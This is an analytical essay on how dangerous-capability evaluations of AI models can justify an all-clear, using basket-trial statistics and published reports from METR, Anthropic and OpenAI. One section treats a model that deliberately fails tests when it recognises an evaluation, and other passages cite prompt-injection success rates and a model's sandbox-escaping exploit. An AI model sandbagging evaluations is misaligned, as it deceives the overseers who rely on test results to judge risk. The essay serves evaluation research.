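*Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* (Zhou and Ji, 2024) describes two trials that show the appeal and the risk of pooling results. Larotrectinib, which targets a gene fusion found in many cancers, shrank tumours in 75% of 55 patients with 12 cancer types. The analysts pooled all the patients, which was reasonable because this fusion drives the disease wherever the tumour is. Vemurafenib also targets a single mutation, but in a trial with 84 patients it showed activity in only some of the cancers with that mutation, including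 one type of lung cancer.

*Partial pooling* is a compromise between analysing each basket separately and combining them all. Let *y*ⱼ be the number of patients in basket *j* who respond, out of *n*ⱼ, and let πⱼ be the true response rate. Let π₀ⱼ be the reference rate that the drug has to beat. A common hierarchical model is

*y*ⱼ ~ Binomial(*n*ⱼ, πⱼ),

γⱼ = logit(πⱼ) − logit(π₀ⱼ),

γⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ²),

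where logit(π) = ln(π/(1 − π)). The first line describes chance variation among patients. The second measures how far the drug improves on the reference rate, and the third treats these improvements as random draws around a common mean μ. The variance σ² controls how much the baskets borrow from each other. If σ² is zero, they all have the same improvement and the model pools them completely. If it is very large, the analysis is practically separate for each basket.

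The model assumes that the baskets are *exchangeable*, meaning that before the trial nobody has reason to expect a better result in one than in another. *From mechanism to phenotype*, a review of basket trials, says that researchers must justify this assumption explicitly and that Bayesian methods do not solve the problem of small samples.

In principle, the data can show how much to borrow, because σ² should be small if the baskets are alike and large if they differ. Freidlin and Korn (2013) tested this idea by simulation in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials* and found that it did not work well. The outcomes appeared to contain too little information to determine whether borrowing was appropriate. Freidlin and Korn thought simple pooling could still be useful when there was a strong reason to expect the same activity in every subgroup.

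Chu and Yuan (2018) explain in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model* that because σ² is the variance between baskets, each basket counts as a single observation of it, however many patients the basket contains. In their simulations, with four tumour types and up to 30 patients in each, the model's estimates of σ² were almost the same whether the drug worked in all four types or only two.

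The next table shows the consequences for a drug meant to raise the response rate from 20% to at least 35%. Both analyses have a 10% false-positive rate per tumour type if the drug works in none of them.

| True response rates | Result | Separate analysis | With borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% in all four types | Detects the effect in a given type | 72% | 97% |
| 35% in one type, 20% in three | Detects the one active type | 72% | 57% |
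| 35% in one type, 15% in three | Detects the one active type | 72% | 41% |
| 45% in three types, 20% in one | Wrongly declares the inactive type active | 10% | 55% |

An active tumour type corresponds to an open pathway. Borrowing helps most when every pathway is open, but such a model is easy to detect without it. It does worst when only one pathway is open, which is when guarding against a mistaken all-clear matters most. The false positives in the last row would be claims that a closed pathway is open, made because other pathways are open. They could lead to unnecessary safeguards, but the overall verdict that the capability is present would still be correct.

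### How shrinkage affects an outlier

Borrowing pulls each basket's estimate towards the common mean, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. A simpler model than the one above shows the effect on the pathway with three successes. Suppose the model gives the average of all pathways the same weight as *K* extra attempts on each one. The estimated success rate is then

(*K* × average + successes) / (*K* + attempts).

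With an average of 0.25% and *K* = 59, the estimate for the outlying pathway falls from 5.1% to 2.7%, well below the threshold. With *K* = 10, it is 4.4%. The result depends heavily on *K*, and the data are weak evidence for which value is right. Although all three successes fell on the same pathway, *K* = 10 fits the 20 results only about twice as well as *K* = 59. Twenty pathways provide more information about how much they differ from each other than four tumour types do, but evidently still not much.

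If the pathways are exchangeable, shrinkage brings the estimated rates closer to the true rates on average. But under the any-pathway rule, the verdict depends on the highest rate, so a method that improves most of the 20 estimates while pulling down the highest can still produce a false all-clear.

#### The case for borrowing

Zhou and Ji acknowledge the controversy but argue that borrowing is still useful. A researcher who uses such a model believes that the baskets are probably alike, so the model's performance when they are alike should count for more. They report that moderate borrowing greatly increased power when the drug worked in every basket, with little loss in mixed cases, where it worked in only some. But those simulations limited the overall false-positive rate only for a drug that worked in no basket. When Zhou and Ji limited it in all six of their scenarios, borrowing usually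 reduced power in the mixed cases.

Borrowing information across groups can help even when the groups differ slightly. *Ethical clinical trial design and differences in treatment effects* considers a trial in three regions, where borrowing raises the power from 70% to 90% if the treatment works equally well in all of them. If the benefit is somewhat smaller in two of the regions, the power in the region with the largest benefit still rises to 79%. But the paper warns of substantial risks if the treatment works in only one region.

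Kaizer, Zabor and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility*, also favour borrowing. They simulated trials with ten baskets of up to 25 patients each. With two active baskets and eight inactive ones, borrowing made little difference to power when the futility rule was lenient, but under the most aggressive rule it lowered power from 49.5% to 44.2%. When the drug worked in no basket, a conventional design with one interim analysis needed an average of 20.3 patients per basket. Checking after every patient from the fifth onwards reduced this to 14.8, and borrowing reduced it only slightly further, to 13.8.

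These arguments are stronger for drugs than for hazard tasks. A basket trial tests one drug with one mechanism, and Zhou and Ji recommend borrowing where that mechanism gives reason to expect similar results. But a red team often looks for pathways that differ from each other. Researchers in an exploratory trial can also accept missing some baskets where the drug works if they find more of the others, but a red team that misses the only open pathway gives a false all-clear.

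An evaluator can still use a hierarchical model to decide where to test next. If the AI being tested succeeds on one pathway, the evaluator should make extra attempts on pathways that need similar skills. The evaluator should not use the hierarchical model to reduce the 59 attempts on a pathway unless they state that the all-clear depends on the assumption that the pathways are alike.

### If the model fails the easiest pathway

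Evaluators could save far more work by making the stronger assumption that a model that fails the easiest pathway will also fail the harder ones. This assumption underlies Goemans and colleagues' advice to test the easiest risk models.

Let *p*ᵢ be the model's success rate on pathway *i*. If pathway 1 is the easiest, so that *p*₁ ≥ *p*ᵢ for every *i*, then 59 failures on it exclude a 5% rate on each of the 20 pathways, and the evaluator saves 1,121 attempts. This order has to hold for the model under test, not just for most models or on average. If the model can complete only pathway 7, an evaluator who tests only pathway 1 will give a false all-clear, however many attempts the test includes.

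A shared step can guarantee the order of difficulty. If the easiest pathway consists of step A alone and every other pathway includes A, then a model that fails at A cannot complete any pathway, which makes A a cut set by itself. A fixed order is also plausible if the pathways differ only in the strength of the defences, as when a model attacks the same server with and without an extra layer of protection. There is much less reason to expect a fixed order between writing malware and recovering a virus, because they require different knowledge.

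Clinical trials make the same kind of assumption. Takeda and colleagues' design for early cancer trials assumes that the drug works at least as well in biomarker-positive patients as in negative ones, so the trial stops for both groups if the drug looks futile in the positive group. They describe this order as a restriction on which cases the design covers, not merely an expectation, and their error guarantee does not apply if the order is wrong. They assume no such order for toxicity and require each group to pass its own safety test, because pooling the results could hide an unacceptably toxic effect in one group. An all-clear is also a claim about safety, so an evaluator has reason to be equally cautious.

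#### Difficulty for people and for models

Experts usually rank pathways by how hard they would be for people. Recent studies suggest that this ranking is a poor predictor of how models perform on individual tasks, although none of the studies tested hazardous abilities.

*The Shared Word* (2026) compares people and language models on Dutch word puzzles, grouping the puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct. The models' accuracy generally rises with human success. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three judgements got wrong and 47% of those that all three got right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three got wrong. The researchers inspected these cases and could not find a single cause. Assuming that a puzzle was beyond this model because three human attempts had failed would usually have been wrong.

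*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) finds that sentence structures that are hard for people can also be hard for models, but not to the same degree. Among these structures, strong models came closest to human accuracy on garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to a wrong first interpretation.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that mark short answers, found no reliable relationship between how much human markers disagreed on a question and how well the systems marked it. The paper attributes human disagreement to ambiguous questions and marking schemes, and many of the systems' failures to children's spelling and the way models split text into tokens. Agreement between markers is only one measure of difficulty, so this result is less relevant to hazard tasks than the puzzles are.

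Even a fairly strong relationship would not be enough, because a ranking can be right about most tasks and still miss the one that a model finds easy, and a single exception makes the all-clear false. A ranking based on earlier models would be a more relevant alternative. But even if 30 earlier models were an independent random sample and all followed the same order, this would rule out only exception rates above about 10%. Models from the same developer are not independent, and the next one may have been trained differently.

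### When one decision explains every failure

Elicitation can fail on several tasks at once, and the most troublesome case is a model that deliberately underperforms whenever it recognises a test. Its failures on different tasks all result from the same decision, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model recognises the evaluation and deliberately fails every task, and that otherwise it tries its best. However many tasks the evaluator adds, the model will fail all of them at least 20% of the time. An all-clear can therefore reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by at most a factor of five. If the evaluator initially put the probability of danger at 10%, it would still be at least about 2.2% after an all-clear. If the model instead decided separately on each of 20 open pathways whether to underperform, the chance of it underperforming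 on all of them would be 0.2^20, or about 1 in 100 trillion.

Kaur makes a general argument of this kind. If a model adopts a single strategic policy once it infers that it is being tested, its safety affects the results only through that policy. By the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, the results then cannot contain more information about the model's safety than the policy does. This limit holds however many tests are combined, even if the information from each test would add up to far more.

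Kaur offers the argument as a reason to doubt that adaptive testing, in which evaluators adjust their prompts to the model's responses, can easily overcome the limits of fixed benchmarks. Kaur does not claim to prove how tight the cap is, and considers the power of adaptive testing against rare harms an important open question. The argument depends on the policy accounting for everything the evaluator observes. If the model fails to recognise some tests or hides an ability imperfectly, the results can reveal more about the ability than the decision to hide it would allow.

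Some ordinary remedies do not address this problem. Kaur points out that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, has carried out one trial, not a hundred. An independent repetition has to start from scratch with a different operator or random seed. This guards against operator mistakes and chance, but a model that recognises tests may recognise the repetition too. Running the procedure on a reference model known to have the ability shows how often the procedure elicits it. Kaur warns that this rate will be too optimistic if the reference model tries its best and the model under test does not.

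To get around the cap, the evaluator needs evidence that does not depend on whether the model cooperates. This could come from studying the model's internal workings or its behaviour in ordinary use, where nothing suggests a test. Suppose such a source would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, independently of the task results. The chance that both the tasks and this source miss it is then 4%, and a 10% prior probability falls to about 0.4% instead of 2.2%. A trial in which people use the model to complete a task may be less independent than it looks, because the same model could recognise the trial as a test and give its users poor advice.

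## How published evaluations decide that they have tested enough

The 59 attempts per pathway in the running example are calculated from a threshold rate and a tolerated miss probability. In recent reports, AI developers usually give other reasons for stopping: experts judge that the model lacks something essential, the model scores below one the developer has already cleared, or the developer treats the capability as present without proving it. An early protocol from METR included a statistical stopping rule, but the rule applied to an average over many tasks.

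### METR's average score

In 2024, METR published an example protocol for testing whether a model can carry out harmful tasks on its own. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from one to four minutes at level 0 to roughly 64 to 256 hours at level 6. The evaluator averages the model's scores over the runs of each task, then over the tasks in each level, and adds up the seven level averages. If the sum is *L*, the model's "horizon" is 4^*L* minutes.

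The evaluator first runs every task once. If the 95% confidence interval for the score includes the danger threshold, the evaluator runs all the tasks again. The evaluator repeats this until the interval, corrected for the repeated checks, lies below the threshold, or until they decide to treat the model as above it. An evaluator who runs out of money before then cannot conclude that the model is below the threshold.

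Averaging can hide a model's success on a single dangerous task. Suppose a model solves every task in the two easiest levels and half of those in the next, which take 15 minutes to an hour. Its level averages sum to 2.5, which gives a horizon of 32 minutes. METR thought a substantial risk of catastrophe was unlikely for any model with a horizon below one hour. Now suppose the model also succeeds in 10% of runs on one of two tasks at the top level. METR's example of a task at this level is breaking into a network with a self-written worm and turning it into a botnet. The horizon rises only to 34 minutes, although the success rate on this task is twice the threshold in the running example.

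METR asks evaluators to check that success rates fall as tasks get harder, and to distrust the score if the rates don't fall. This check might catch the model in the example, but it relies on the evaluator's judgement.

METR averaged over tasks because a maximum is noisier and a single memorised task can distort it. If one success were enough to cross the threshold, the verdict could change from one evaluation to the next, and a developer could repeat the evaluation until it got the result it wanted. Most of METR's tasks were also routine jobs, and an autonomous system would have to complete dozens of them in sequence, so a 10% success rate on one means little. METR accepted that a task such as building a bioweapon, where one success in many parallel attempts matters, would need different treatment.

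The complaint about noise also applies to the running example, but evaluators can reduce the noise by allowing one success in 93 attempts on each pathway, without averaging across pathways. METR has since turned to the 50% time horizon, which it used for GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure also condenses many tasks into one number, which is more useful for following a trend than for closing individual pathways.

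### Anthropic's verdicts on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capability but not CB-2.

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) argues that Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2 because of weaknesses that experts found. The model performed much like an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. It struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. Anthropic concludes that the model cannot replace scarce human experts.

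This resembles a cut-set argument. If every route to a novel weapon requires an original idea, a model that cannot supply one cannot replace an expert who can. The other two weaknesses are less reassuring, because an attacker might give the model full papers to read, and a user with the right training could spot its errors. Even the first weakness is hard to interpret without a success rate, since a model that "struggled" might produce a workable idea once in ten attempts or once in a thousand. Anthropic had already found the CB-2 verdict on Claude Mythos 5 much less clear than its verdicts on previous models.

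Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in either of two ways, so ruling it out requires evidence against both. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, well below the 85% that Anthropic expects of a model able to replace its researchers. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it could attribute to AI. METR's external testing supported the overall conclusion.

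Here Anthropic combines its evidence as the any-pathway rule requires. Random error is also a minor concern, because even 100 independent problems would put the score within about 10 percentage points of the true rate. The 85% figure is more doubtful. If a model could replace researchers while scoring 55% on this test, more attempts would not reveal that the figure was wrong.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a controlled trial by Anthropic in which groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The institute listed no such trial by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

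A trial of this size can detect a large benefit but cannot rule out a moderate one. With ten people in each group, a test at the 2.5% level has 80% power to detect a difference in average scores of about 1.25 standard deviations. If none of the ten people with access to Claude had produced a workable plan, that result would have ruled out only success rates above 26%.

### Clearing a model by comparison

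Anthropic tests its smaller models less. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, was not at the frontier, so Anthropic ran only automated tests of its chemical and biological ability, without experts or human participants. It then concluded that Haiku was below the CB-2 threshold because it judged Haiku less capable in this area than four models that had not reached the threshold.

The comparison saves expensive expert time, but it assumes that the smaller model is weaker on every pathway that matters. Haiku predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did. Anthropic points out that Haiku struggled to use these predictions to design new sequences, and that it had trouble with longer, open-ended research. Under the any-pathway rule, a lower average score would not make an exception like this harmless, so it needs an explanation of this kind.

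Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 5 on AI research because the model scored below Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. That is a stronger comparison than the one for Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic describes as weaker than Opus 5 on "most" tests.

A lower score on every test can be weak evidence that a model is less capable if there are few tests. Haiku scored below Opus 5 on all four automated tests related to CB-1. If the two models were equally capable and the tests were independent, this would still happen one time in 16. Comparisons also depend on the other model having been judged correctly. If Anthropic was wrong to clear Opus 5.5 on CB-2, scoring lower than Opus 5.5 is little evidence that Haiku is safe.

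OpenAI similarly shortened its report on GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life-sciences model built on GPT-5.5, by omitting evaluation results for the model's non-biological capabilities because they were comparable to those of GPT-5.5. It tested the model in biology and chemistry, where the extra training could have changed the results, and rated it High but below Critical.

#### When the model passes most of the tests

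Evaluators can give an all-clear based on a model's failures only while the model still fails. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had already saturated many concrete evaluations, meaning it scored too high for them to measure further progress. Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risk was low, but had to rely on judgement. Its revised policy puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

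Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, objects that Anthropic's autonomy evaluations are fully saturated and that the company now relies on general impressions. The complaint is fair about error rates. A developer can still argue that success on saturated tests is not sufficient for harm, but would need harder tasks or evidence from outside the tests to support that argument. Repeating the saturated tests would add almost nothing.

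Mowshowitz also doubts that OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 would have detected new dangerous capabilities. In *GPT 5.5*, he suggests that every laboratory run all the tests that any laboratory runs. This would improve coverage, but it would also produce more false alarms if each developer treated success on any test as proof of danger.

### OpenAI's evidence about Astra

OpenAI's evaluation of Astra ended by finding that the capability was present. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training (contamination), so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6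 Sol on this test and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

In the expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox (the barrier that isolates it from the rest of the computer). It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

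OpenAI reached its verdict from the evidence as a whole. It stated no rule that a model must do well on every evaluation, and the any-pathway rule doesn't require this. But the perfect score on ExploitBench alone would not have been enough, because that test starts from known flaws and the threshold concerns unknown ones. The expert assessments are more direct evidence of whether the model meets the threshold. A working attack on a hardened browser is hard to attribute to luck, so evaluators have little need to run dozens of attempts.

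The remaining judgement is about scope. The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and to work without human intervention, whereas OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system and did not specify how much the experts had guided the model. The 20 newer flaws would also be too few to rule out the capability in a weaker model, because one failed attempt at each would exclude only an average success rate above 14%.

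### Which verdicts have a calculable error rate

The table compares how METR, Anthropic and OpenAI combined their evidence. "Not given" means not given in *Path to Astra* or in the summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub.

| Report | Hazard | Tasks | Attempts per task | How results combine | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, example protocol | Autonomous harm | Seven levels of difficulty | One, then more if needed | Average | Confidence interval below the threshold, or model treated as above it |
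| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Not given | Not given | Expert judgement | Known weaknesses remain |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | Automated AI research | One internal test described, number of problems not given | Not given | Evidence against both alternatives | Score well below 85%, no sustained doubling of progress |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 | Chemical and biological weapons | Four automated tests for CB-1 | Not given | Comparison with other models | CB-1 assumed; stronger models had not reached CB-2 |
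| OpenAI, Astra | Cyberattacks | ExploitBench, 20 newer flaws and expert assessments | Not given | Judgement on all the evidence | Critical threshold met |

Under METR's protocol, an evaluator can calculate an error rate for the average score but not for individual tasks. *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's summaries do not contain enough detail to calculate an error rate for any of their verdicts on dangerous capabilities. Both companies direct readers to their system cards for fuller results.

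Anthropic's summaries are more precise about how well its models resist attack. In one test, an automated attacker tried to trick Claude Fable 5.1 into harmful actions while the model operated a computer. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded twice, in two different scenarios. Anthropic reports the average success rate, 0.07%, but the highest rate for any scenario matters more because a real attacker can choose the scenario. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 1.5% for a scenario with no successes and about 2.35% for one with a single success, which is about 33 times the reported average. The attempts are not independent if the attacker learns from earlier ones, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

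Another of these tests shows that an average can hide large differences between settings. Attackers who hid instructions in web pages, emails and other content succeeded against Haiku 5.5 within 15 tries 7.1% of the time overall. The rate was 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface and 0.2% in coding. Because Anthropic publishes this breakdown, readers can apply the any-pathway rule themselves.

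### What a clean result can show

Kaur's audit asks how much a test can prove if the model never produces a harmful response. The *evidential ceiling* of a procedure is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget. If the harm rate is *p*ᵤ under elevated risk and *p*ₛ under acceptable risk, *n* clean responses multiply the odds of elevated risk by

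[(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on all 520 reduces the odds of elevated risk by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.3, so a 50% chance of elevated risk falls to 43%.

Kaur applied such calculations to eight evaluation suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. An evaluation needs 299 clean responses to keep the probability of wrongly certifying a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%, and seven of the suites are large enough. For a harm rate of 0.1%, it needs 2,995, more than any of the suites contains. A model with that harm rate would produce no harmful responses on AdvBench 59% of the time, and none on the largest suite 12% of the time. For a harm rate of one in 100,000, an evaluation needs almost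 300,000 prompts, three times the number Kaur treats as the feasible limit.

These figures depend only on each suite's size and an assumed harm rate, so they do not measure the suites' quality. Most of the suites measure whether a model gives harmful answers, one measures whether it refuses harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice test. None of them tests dangerous capabilities as hazard tasks do, but the same arithmetic applies to successes on a hazard task.

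Even the favourable result at 1% is too optimistic for the any-pathway rule, because it applies to a suite as a whole. If AdvBench's 520 prompts covered 20 pathways equally, each pathway would have 26 prompts, and if all 26 failed, that would exclude only success rates above 11%. Kaur also found that prompts in two of the suites differ measurably from ordinary user requests. These prompts may still resemble real attacks, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

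Many published results lack the numbers for even these simple calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. None gave enough information about correlation between trials. Missing numbers also limit what readers can conclude from the system card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response that its scoring rated worse than a fixed refusal, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the interval applies to the rate per prompt and not to the rate per response that users would face.

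Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes the unit of testing, the number of independent trials, the number of harmful results and the correlation between them. Developers already have most of this information when they finish an evaluation. Publishing it would help outsiders check whether claims of absence are statistically underpowered, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi judged several published claims to be.

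### Treating a capability as present without proof

A developer can also stop testing by adopting the safeguards that a dangerous model would need. In statistical terms, it stops trying to reject the null hypothesis that the capability is present. This cannot produce a false all-clear, and the developer does not have to claim that it has found the capability.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes an early precautionary decision. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give significant help with biological weapons, so it released the model under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a precautionary "High" rating for biology in July 2025, and gave GPT-5.3-Codex one for cybersecurity in February 2026. Anthropic still finds it difficult to say whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold, but treats its recent models as though they do.

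OpenAI used the same approach with Astra at a higher level. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of evaluations, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical capability. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, having strengthened its safeguards in the meantime. It released the model two days later with the protections outlined in its *Safety overview* (2026). Waiting for proof would have delayed the work on safeguards by more than three weeks. Any attempts spent trying to prove that the capability was absent would have been wasted, because Astra had it.

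The precaution also has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first limited its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, so many defenders could not use them. It warned that its monitoring might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Anthropic applies safeguards to Opus 5.5 that restrict some legitimate biology research, even though it concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

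#### When the precaution is worth its cost

Kaur's framework includes a rule for weighing the loss from releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards against the loss from taking unnecessary precautions. Let *C* be the first loss divided by the second. The developer should release the model without the precautions only if the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1/*C*. The rule assumes that the precautions work.

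Suppose *C* is 100. In the running example, with a 2% prior for each pathway, the residual risk after 59 failures on every pathway is 2.0%, or odds of about 1 to 49. The evaluator can now give an all-clear under a 5% limit on false all-clears, but the developer should still use the safeguards because the odds are above 1 to 100. After 73 failures per pathway, the odds fall below that level and the safeguards are no longer worth using. If *C* is 1,000, reaching that point takes 118 failures per pathway, or 2,360 in total. At the earlier price of $200 per attempt, these cost $472,000, which may be much less than the cost of delaying a major release.

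More attempts on the listed pathways cannot remove every doubt, and this can therefore be a better reason for precautions than the price of the attempts. If there is a 10% chance, as assumed earlier, that an unlisted pathway is open, the odds of danger stay at 1 to 9 or higher, so safeguards are the better choice under the rule whenever *C* exceeds 9. More attempts also cannot remove the doubt if the model might recognise the tests and deliberately fail them. Precautions also make sense for a model whose success rate is just below the threshold, because showing that it is below could take thousands of attempts on a single pathway.

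Precautionary ratings give developers less reason to find out which pathways are open, so they may apply broad safeguards where narrower ones would be enough. A developer that assigns a precautionary rating also still needs an all-clear for the next level. Once Anthropic assumes that a model has reached CB-1, for example, it no longer needs an all-clear for known weapons, but it still needs one for CB-2. OpenAI likewise still has to exclude Critical after rating a model High. At the highest level, a developer that cannot give an all-clear has no higher rating to assign as a precaution, and must either show that its safeguards are sufficient or hold the model back.
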